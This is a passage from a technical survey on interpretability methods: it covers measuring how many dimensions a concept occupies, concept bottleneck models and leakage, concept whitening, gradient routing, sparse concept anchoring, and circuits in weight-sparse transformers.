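and moving forward by three days is the same rotation from any starting day. Engels and colleagues, who found such circles in language models, call a feature like this irreducible. Roughly, this means that no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or of which only one is ever nonzero. The two coordinates of the circle are uncorrelated, but knowing one of them leaves at most two possible days.

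A single number, such as a person's age in the earlier example, can take up several dimensions if its values lie along a curve. A feature t with coordinates (t, t²) needs two dimensions, and adding t³ would make it three. Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and Hahn, found a different structure in models that add numbers, where digits with different place values, such as ones and tens, have separate subspaces.

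Curvature also means that a concept hidden from linear probes may still be detectable by nonlinear ones. Suppose we want to erase "weekend" from the circle of days. The averages for weekends and weekdays differ only along the axis that passes midway between Saturday and Sunday, so LEACE removes that axis. On the other axis, Saturday and Sunday lie at ±0.43, and the weekdays at 0, ±0.78 and ±0.97. Both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe can still identify both weekend days.

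To address this problem, *MANCE* (2026) first applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the variances of the two groups differ most. In the example, this would remove the second axis. Together, these steps remove at most three of a representation's 768 to 5,376 dimensions. But groups with equal averages and variances can still differ in the shape of their distributions, so the method then searches for the remaining nonlinear traces, considering only changes that follow the curved shape of the data. Preventing every nonlinear probe from detecting the concept may therefore require removing more than three directions.

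### One concept, four counts

The circle of days shows why the methods disagree. Suppose that it has a radius of 1 and lies in a plane perpendicular to everything else in the layer:

| Method | Dimensions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of limited rank | 1 or 2 | Seven points can have separate positions on a line, but they are closer together |
| Linear erasure | 2 | The averages for the seven days span a plane |
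| Swap | 2 | Swapping one coordinate would mix two days |
| Partition, with blocks of 32 | at least 32 | No subspace can be smaller than a block |

A probe needs one or two dimensions, depending on the noise. Neighboring days are 0.87 apart on the circle. On a suitably tilted line, the smallest gap between two days is only 0.19, so it takes much less noise to confuse them. If the seven days lay along seven perpendicular directions instead of on a circle, erasure and swapping would each need six dimensions, but one would still be enough for a probe if the noise were low enough.

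This also helps explain the numbers for part of speech in BERT, where a probe needed 4 to 10 dimensions for 45 tags and LEACE removed 17 for a coarser set of 18. The probe needs only enough dimensions to keep most tags apart, but erasure has to remove every difference between the tags' average representations, however small.

Erasure and swapping can also disagree. If a coordinate is 0 when a concept is absent, and 1 or −1 equally often when it is present, its average is 0 in both cases and LEACE removes nothing. A swap must still include that coordinate if later layers use its absolute value. Conversely, if a coordinate's average differs between the two cases but later layers ignore it, erasure removes it even though swapping it alone would not change the output.

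The swap count is probably the best guide for someone who wants to reserve dimensions for a concept before training, provided it passes the checks for illusions. It is the only one of the four that directly tests whether a chosen number of dimensions carries the information later layers need about a named concept.

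## Giving a concept its own units during training, and the cost in accuracy

Searching a trained network for a concept can find only what the network happened to learn. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier to detect attributes such as wing color, and the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time. A network they trained to represent each attribute in its own unit was wrong about 3.4% of the time.

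A researcher who knows in advance which concepts matter can assign each one its own units before training, and then knows which units to inspect or edit. However, someone has to label examples of each concept, and the network may be less accurate because it can no longer arrange its features purely to suit the task.

### Concept bottleneck models

The strictest way to do this is a concept bottleneck model. One of its layers has exactly one unit per named concept, and everything after that layer receives only the values of those units. Koh and colleagues built such models by resizing one layer of an ordinary network and adding a loss that compares each unit with the label for its concept. They trained them in three ways:

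- Independent: the first part learns to predict the concepts from the image, and the second part learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: the first part learns in the same way, but the second part learns from the first part's predictions.
- Joint: both parts learn together, from a weighted sum of the error in the answer and the errors in the concepts.

One task was to identify 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical measurements such as the narrowing of the joint space. The table gives the share of birds that each model misidentified and the root-mean-square error of the knee grades.

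| Model | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network with a layer of the same width | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network without that layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

An ordinary network was about as accurate with a narrow layer of 112 or ten unnamed units as without one. For birds, accuracy fell only when the units had to match named concepts, and the loss ranged from 2.4 percentage points for joint training to 6.8 for sequential training. Judging by the last row, the bottleneck's true loss is slightly larger, because an ordinary network improves when it gets the same concept labels. The joint bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate than that network.

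On the knee data, the joint and sequential bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The sequential bottleneck matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data.

### When the gap disappears

A bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as

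I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The left side is the information that the input X adds about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. The knee measurements nearly meet this condition because radiologists use them to assign the grade.

A network can lose accuracy even with a complete set of concepts if it predicts them badly. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a perfect list of attributes would identify any species whose combination is unique. But at an error rate of 3.4%, the network gets nearly four of the 112 attributes wrong in an average picture. The joint bottleneck probably does better than the other two because it can adjust its concept scores to make up for such errors.

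Koh and colleagues also analyzed a linear model in which the answer depends only on the concepts. They compared how far an independent bottleneck and an ordinary model stay above the lowest possible error as the training set grows. The ratio of these two excess errors is at most

(ρσ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where ρ is the number of concepts divided by the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. If both ρ and σ_C²/σ_Y² are 0.1, the bottleneck has at most 18% of the ordinary model's excess error. A bottleneck can therefore improve accuracy when a few cleanly labeled concepts determine a noisy answer.

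Giving concepts their own units can also improve accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images in which each bird species appeared against its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%.

Accuracy falls much more when important concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an independent bottleneck on the bird task with only 22 concepts, and its accuracy was 47.6%. The rest of the network cannot distinguish species that share the same 22 values, even though 22 yes-or-no concepts have about four million possible combinations, far more than 200 species require.

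### Leakage

A concept unit usually outputs a score, such as 0.8, instead of a yes or no. The score can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose a dataset contains crows and ravens, all with black wings, and the unit for "black wings" outputs 0.8 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit classifies the wings correctly for every bird. But later layers can use the score to tell the two species apart, even though the true concept label is the same for both.

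Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms, where Ĉᵢ is the network's representation of concept i and Cᵢ is its true label:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j

In the example, the label provides 0 bits of information about the species and the score provides 1 bit, so there is task leakage.

High accuracy does not rule out leakage, and may result from it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both definitions into measures of leakage and compares pairs of models that have similar accuracies but leak different amounts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that uses the concepts least correlated with the answer. One classifier predicts the answer from the true labels of these concepts, and a second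 predicts it from the network's scores for them. If the second does much better, the scores must contain information about the answer that the labels lack.

These quantities are hard to estimate when each concept has many coordinates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. The number of features and the number of concepts also strongly affected leakage.

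Leakage makes it harder to correct a model by editing its concepts. In the crow and raven example, someone who sees a score of 0.8 might raise it to 1, since the wings are certainly black. The edit is correct, but it removes the only information that separated the two species. Koh and colleagues observed a similar problem in a joint model whose training gave the concepts very little weight. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error in the knee grades. But in their better-trained knee models, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

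### Wider concept units and unnamed units

Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. As *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes, every concept has one vector for when it is present and another for when it is absent. The network computes both from the input and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

A person who knows that the concept is present can set p to 1. The vector v⁺ still depends on the input, so it can carry other information after the correction. In the example above, v⁺ could differ between crows and ravens even though both have black wings.

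The extra information requires more width. With 16 numbers per concept, the 112 bird attributes would need 1,792 coordinates instead of 112. The number of coordinates assigned to a concept would then no longer measure how many the concept itself needs, since most of them could represent other things.

Another solution is to keep one unit per concept and add unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga trained such a hybrid with 22 concept units and 500 unnamed ones on the reduced bird task. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. In both models, the concept units gave a picture with the concept a higher score than a picture without it about 94% of the time.

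Correcting a concept unit in a hybrid of this size normally doesn't change the answer, because the unnamed units can supply the same information. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a loss that penalized the network for errors in its answer when all concept scores were replaced with their true values. The network then learned to take each concept from its own unit and to use the unnamed units for the rest, which he calls "benign leakage". He argues that models with incomplete concepts need this leakage to be accurate.

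As evidence that the hybrid uses concepts properly, he compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent bottlenecks share when trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, only two were the same.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hundreds of small weights can together matter more than five large ones. When Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, removed all but the five largest weights per species from an earlier bottleneck model for birds, 49% of its predictions changed. The hybrid's gain of 26 points must also come from information beyond its 22 concepts, so a list of those concepts cannot fully explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, but points out that a strict bottleneck with the same concepts describes the birds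 just as incompletely and is much less accurate.

### Accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts

Many recent bottleneck models use concepts that a language model proposes, which makes it easy to add hundreds of them. Srivastava and colleagues prove that accuracy then says little about whether the concepts mean anything. They consider a trained network of width m, followed by q "concepts" that are just random weighted sums of its activations. A linear classifier on these sums can imitate any linear classifier on the original activations, with an expected squared error of at most

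σ²(1 − q/m)‖w‖² if q < m, and 0 if q ≥ m

where w contains the weights of the original classifier and σ² is the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The error disappears at q = m because m random sums almost always determine all m activations, so the final layer can undo the mixing. A layer with 512 meaningless concepts therefore loses nothing from a network of width 512.

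To make comparisons fairer, they limited how many concepts the final layer could use per class on average. This average, called the number of effective concepts, is the number of nonzero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. They measured accuracy at a limit of five and also averaged it over six limits from 5 to 30.

LF-CBM, an earlier method, scores concepts with the help of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check whether a proposed concept is visible in each training picture. These are the accuracies when all methods start from the same CLIP network:

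| Concept layer | CIFAR-100, limit 5 | CIFAR-100, average | ImageNet, limit 5 | ImageNet, average | Birds, limit 5 | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 47.2% | 18.0% | 39.6% | 25.4% | 40.1% |
| LF-CBM | 56.5% | 62.2% | 52.9% | 62.2% | 31.4% | 52.7% |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 66.5% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 66.0% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, random concepts gain more accuracy from a higher limit than LF-CBM or VLG-CBM concepts, as expected if the final layer gradually reconstructs the original activations. On the bird dataset, LF-CBM gains the most. VLG-CBM gains little on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so five of its concepts per class already provide most of the information its final layer can use.

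However, meaningless concepts can score well even with a limit of five. When the bird classifier started from a different network, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for LF-CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. If a network already separates the species well, a few random sums of its activations may be enough to recognize each one.

A layer can have many more than five units when each class is limited to five effective concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that its model used 253 different concepts for birds and 2,343 for ImageNet at this limit. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a method that uses every concept for every class, so it could have only five concepts in total under the limit. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 3.8%.

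Part of the loss in accuracy comes from limiting the number of connections rather than from naming the units. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared methods at about 30 effective concepts. An ordinary network was the most accurate on every dataset, but a version of it with a sparse final layer did poorly, even though it had no named concepts either.

A different restriction limits how many concepts may be active in each picture. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), keeping only the five highest concept scores for each picture reduced LF-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 39.7% to 25.0%, so the lower scores evidently contained useful information.

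The starting value of 39.7% is also well below the 56.5% that Srivastava and colleagues report for the same method, dataset and limit. Absolute accuracies from different papers are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a bottleneck loses. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead compares each bottleneck with the network it was built from, and reports the difference in accuracy together with the number of concepts.

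### Concept whitening and gradient routing

A network can also have named units without passing everything through them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a layer's batch normalization, a common step that rescales each coordinate, with a step that also removes the correlations between coordinates. They then align some of the axes with chosen concepts. The combined operation is

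h′ = Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of h, as in the LEACE formula, and Q is a rotation. The first part makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. Any rotation preserves this property, so the method is free to choose one that gives examples of a concept high values on that concept's axis.

Chen and colleagues report that they can use this operation in any layer without hurting predictive performance. This is plausible because the operation keeps the full width and is invertible, so it loses no information and a later layer could in principle undo it.

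The operation limits how well the axes can match correlated concepts. Suppose two concepts each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their axes must be uncorrelated, so they cannot both match perfectly. At best, the average correlation between each axis and its concept is (√1.6 + √0.4)/2, or about 0.95. The mismatch grows as the concepts become more correlated. For example, if a layer has axes for both "bed" and "bedroom", a high value on the "bed" axis may not correspond exactly to the presence of a bed.

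Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which data. Normally, each training example updates the whole network using gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by masks that depend on the example, where a mask of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it (*Gradient Routing*, 2024).

For instance, a researcher could reserve ten of a layer's 100 units for text about viruses. On passages labeled as being about viruses, the masks would block the gradients to the other 90 units, so in that layer these passages would update only the weights leading into the reserved ten. The labels can be as coarse as a split of the training documents into two groups.

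The masks do not change the activations, so the network can still use all 100 units to process every passage. But blocking updates may reduce accuracy, because the other units cannot learn anything from the labeled passages, including ordinary grammar. The size of the reduction depends on how many passages have the label and how much of their content the network can learn from unlabeled passages.

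### Sparse Concept Anchoring

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fix the position of a few concepts and let the network arrange the others. They tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The inputs were colors, each given as amounts of red, green and blue. The middle layer had four or five dimensions, and the network rescaled every activation vector there to length 1.

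Training minimized the reconstruction error plus some of the following penalties. In these penalties, ĥ is the rescaled activation vector and v is the direction chosen for the concept, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for red.

| Penalty | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to a direction | 1 − ⟨ĥ, v⟩ | Labeled examples |
| Attraction to a subspace | Sum of ĥᵢ² over the coordinates outside it | Labeled examples |
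| Repulsion from a direction | ⟨ĥ, v⟩ if positive, otherwise 0 | All examples |
| Repulsion from a subspace | Sum of ĥᵢ² over the coordinates inside it | All examples |
| Separation | Average of ⟨ĥ, ĥ′⟩¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples | All examples |

The subspace version is for concepts that need more than one dimension, like the circles in the previous section. It confines the examples to certain coordinates without specifying their positions within that subspace. The separation penalty keeps different colors from having nearly identical vectors. Because of the high exponent, two vectors with an inner product of 0.99 contribute 0.37 to the average, while two with an inner product of 0.9 contribute only 0.00003.

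The method needs few labels. Each network received about 83 labels for red among 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%. The labels were deliberately unreliable: pure red got one only 8% of the time, and similar colors got one less often.

The supervision was less sparse than these percentages suggest. The training colors came from an 8 × 8 × 8 grid of 512 colors, so each color appeared almost 190 times on average. Given the labeling formula, we expect about 15 of the 83 labels to fall on pure red and the rest on nearby colors. In language model training, the same input rarely appears this often, so there are fewer chances to label it.

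The penalties also required careful tuning. Fraser and Wielopolski changed the penalty weights during training and could not find fixed weights that worked. To reserve a dimension for red, they first used strong repulsion to clear it, then used attraction to pull red into it.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red from the trained networks. Suppression subtracts the part of an activation vector that points in the red direction. Deletion permanently sets to zero all weights into and out of the red dimension, and the network then rescales what remains to length 1. The table shows how much each intervention increased the mean squared error for different colors.

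| Network | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, gray, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions, attraction only | Suppression | +0.28 | +0.00 | +0.00 |
| Four dimensions, attraction only | Deletion | +0.33 | +0.34 | +0.00 |
| Five dimensions, with repulsion | Suppression | +0.21 | +0.00 | +0.00 |
| Five dimensions, with repulsion | Deletion | +0.34 | +0.00 | +0.00 |

In the four-dimensional network, deleting the red dimension also destroyed the representation of cyan. The network had apparently stored red and its opposite, cyan, on the same axis, with red near +1 and cyan near −1. The attraction penalty allows this because it only controls where red goes. Without the shared coordinate, the vectors for both colors are close to zero, and rescaling them to length 1 sends them in some unrelated direction.

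Suppression left cyan intact because the full formula acts only on vectors whose inner product with the red direction is positive. Suppression can therefore separate two features that share an axis, much as a ReLU readout does. Deletion removes the whole axis, so deleting a concept is safe only if no other concept uses that dimension.

Fraser and Wielopolski compare the error for deleted red with 1/3, the average error if the network replaced red with a random color. The two values are close, but this doesn't show that the replacement is random, because replacing pure red with black, yellow or magenta would also give an error of exactly 1/3.

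In the five-dimensional network, two penalties pushed all colors away from the red dimension and from the direction opposite red. Cyan moved elsewhere, and deleting the dimension no longer harmed it. It would be easy to conclude that the fifth dimension made the difference, but the two networks differed in several other ways:

- The four-dimensional network had one hidden layer of 16 units on each side of the middle layer, while the five-dimensional one had two layers of 10.
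- Only the five-dimensional network had repulsion penalties.
- Only the four-dimensional network also attracted vivid colors to a plane.
- The penalty weights followed different schedules.

Another experiment rules out the vivid colors as the cause. In a four-dimensional network that anchored only red, deletion still increased the error for cyan by 0.25. To separate the other factors, someone would have to train four-dimensional networks with repulsion and five-dimensional networks without it, keeping the layers the same.

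The extra dimension should matter for a geometric reason. Colors vary in three ways, and vectors of length 1 in four dimensions form a three-dimensional surface, which is just enough to give each color its own position. If red gets one of the four dimensions to itself, the other colors have only a two-dimensional surface left, and a continuous encoder cannot give all of them different positions there. With five dimensions, they still have a three-dimensional surface. The repulsion penalties might therefore have worked in four dimensions only by making the reconstruction of other colors worse.

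### Selected models and typical models

For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks from different random starts and chose one, so the models in the table are not typical. They scored each network on reconstruction error, on how well the colors followed the intended arrangement, and on selectivity, which measures how closely the damage to each color depends on its similarity to red. They discarded every network that another one matched or beat on all three scores, then chose the most selective of the rest.

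For suppression in four dimensions, the chosen network had a selectivity of 0.99 on the R² scale, and across all 60 runs it was 0.95 ± 0.02, so the result hardly depended on which network was chosen. For deletion in five dimensions, the chosen network had a selectivity of 0.98, but across the 60 runs it was 0.86 ± 0.15. Clean deletion is therefore much less reliable than it appears from the table, and a single training run might not produce it.

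The same method worked for a concept with two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski attracted vivid colors to a plane in a four-dimensional network, where the colors formed a circle of hues. Deleting both dimensions of the plane increased the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but by 0.00 for black, gray and white.

Before any intervention, all these networks reconstructed each listed color with an error of 0.00. Anchoring therefore reduced the selected networks' accuracy very little, if at all, although reconstructing three numbers is an easy task.

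### Anchoring in a small transformer

In 2026, a follow-up experiment anchored red in a transformer of width 64 that learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" with a vocabulary of 216 colors. The labels applied to whole equations rather than individual words, and only 0.12% of the training equations had one.

This made it harder to control where the model represented the concept. With attraction alone, every position in an equation containing red moved toward the direction chosen for red, including the plus and equals signs, and unrelated colors moved with them. Adding repulsion separated the other colors from red again. Making the attraction penalty act mainly on the positions already closest to the red direction concentrated the effect on the word "red".

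All the anchored versions were within 0.02 of the unanchored transformer's accuracy. Nobody has suppressed or deleted red in these transformers, so it is unknown whether they would lose red without losing other colors. A transformer could be harder to edit than an autoencoder because information about a color can also reach the output through other positions.

### The share of width that reserved dimensions take

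One reserved dimension is 1/64, or about 1.6%, of this transformer's width. Ten would be 15.6%. The shares are much smaller in larger models:

| Width | One reserved dimension | Ten reserved dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (color autoencoder) | 20% | impossible |
| 64 (color transformer) | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.024% | 0.24% |

The bottleneck models show that these percentages can be unrelated to the accuracy a network would lose. Koh and colleagues assigned every unit of a layer to a named concept in both of their tasks, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points for birds and not at all for knees.

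The share also overstates how much capacity the other features lose, because a concept that matters to the task would take up some capacity even without anchoring. If red already used 0.6 of a dimension, giving it a full one would take only 0.4 from the other features.

How much the lost capacity reduces accuracy depends on the task. If a layer of width 64 holds far more features than dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/64. Confining them to 54 dimensions raises it to about 1/54, which is 19% more interference. This could reduce accuracy a lot if the layer is barely wide enough for its features, or not at all if later layers can tolerate the interference. The color transformer probably has dimensions to spare, because its width is 64 and colors vary in only three ways. A four-dimensional color autoencoder has none to spare, so reserving one could ruin its reconstructions.

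Anchoring more concepts also makes training harder, regardless of the network's width. The five-dimensional autoencoder needed one attraction penalty and two repulsion penalties for red alone. Anchoring ten concepts the same way would add 30 penalties, each with its own schedule. The penalties for overlapping concepts, such as red and orange, would also pull the same examples in different directions.

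## What it costs to make a whole small model interpretable

Giving chosen concepts their own units makes only part of a network readable. A more ambitious aim is to train a network in which people can follow every calculation, including those that involve features nobody named in advance. Compared with an ordinary network, such a network may be less accurate, need more width or need more computing, depending on what researchers hold equal.

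### The trade-off curve

Suppose we train several language models and plot each one as a point. One axis shows capability, measured by pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token of its general training text. The other shows interpretability, measured by the size of the smallest circuit that can do a simple task. A circuit is some of the network's neurons and the connections between them. Lower is better on both axes.

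The trade-off curve joins the models for which no other model has both a lower loss and fewer connections. For example, model A might have a loss of 1.2 and need 400 connections for a task, while model B has a loss of 1.3 and needs only 50. Both are on the curve. A model with a loss of 1.35 and 80 connections is not, because B has a lower loss and fewer connections. A change in training that turns A into B moves the model along the curve, while one that produces a loss of 1.2 with 50 connections shifts the curve.

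### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, plotted this curve for small transformers trained on Python code. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron in a feedforward block reads from every coordinate of the residual stream and writes to every coordinate. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Training repeats two steps:

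1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Training starts with all the weights and reduces the number kept to a target over the first half of the run. A weight that has become zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. If one weight in 100 were nonzero, a neuron with 2,048 inputs would be connected to about 20 of them.

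The models included a dense table of how strongly each token predicts the next, which fed directly into the output, so they were not sparse throughout. Without the table, the models would have used neurons to represent these simple statistics.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes its activation at the average over the training data (mean ablation).

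An optimizer then adjusted the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of active nodes. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the small circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

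Comparing models by their number of connections favors sparse models. If 20 neurons read from 20 coordinates, a dense model has 400 connections between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. A model with fewer connections is easier to trace by hand, but the smaller count does not prove that it uses fewer neurons.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works in two steps:

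1. The first feedforward block computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

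The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They found that some, but not all, of the nodes had a single meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all previous tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 that one open bracket gives among 20.

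The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. The complete model also closed a simple list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained an unmatched opening bracket. These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its size is, because Gao and colleagues tested them on the complete model rather than the pruned one. But this circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

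### More zeros or more width

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss, which moved the model along the tradeoff curve between the two. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the curve shifted, and both loss and circuit size improved.

Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of entries in each weight matrix. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, there are more ways to arrange them, and each neuron is simpler because it has half as many connections on average.

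Forcing some activations to be zero improved the trade-off, but forcing too many to be zero made it worse. Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made circuits larger.

The conclusion also depends on how one measures interpretability. Gao and colleagues also restricted every node in a circuit to two values, to test whether one could explain the circuit without knowing the exact strength of each activation. The results were noisy, but this generally harmed circuits less in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

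### The cost in computing

Weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar capability, mainly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying complete blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. A program must therefore either multiply by the zeros, which wastes most of its multiplications, or skip them and lose most of the chip's speed. Training also requires calculations for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become nonzero again.

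Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that a simple way to guarantee sparse interactions has "a terrible cost" because it makes training expensive.

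One possible way around the cost is to train sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In one test, changing the value that represents the type of quotation mark in a sparse model, then translating that change to the dense model, made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

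### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore examines whether one short rule can describe when a weight matters across all of a model's training text.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Restoring the weight only where a rule held had to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing it, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. They rejected any rule that held for more than half of all tokens, because restoring the weight under a rule that always holds would undo the whole increase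 without explaining anything.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text reliably passed the test.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
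| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match any of these columns.)

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same data. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights as the other, but more than 90% of its nonzero weights had no rule that reliably explained them. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter had such a rule.

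The exact percentages depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. Most rules used only one token or its neighbors, so a weight that responds to the meaning of a sentence would count as unexplained. Even a perfect rule would show only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

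### Interpretable but possibly unfaithful

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the original network does it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the method in two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, which removes the advantage that sparse models get from having few connections. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

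But the pruning method also found circuits for behavior that the model did not have. One task was to continue sentences such as "when rita went to the woods" with "she" or "he", and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy.

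This is possible because pruning is a kind of training. There are about 2²⁹⁰ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and the optimizer has to find only one that separates ten names into two groups. The network presumably already distinguishes male from female names, so the search only has to find nodes that connect this distinction to the wrong words.

Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In one circuit, an attention head gave equal weight to every position, whereas in the original model it focused on the name. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes, including one that responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the original.

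The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the first name, but the two names had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning. A circuit could therefore succeed by predicting the pronoun that does not match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

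Part of the problem may come from normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most contributions to the activation vector, so normalization enlarges the few that remain. When Drori kept the scale from the original network, circuits became much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another.

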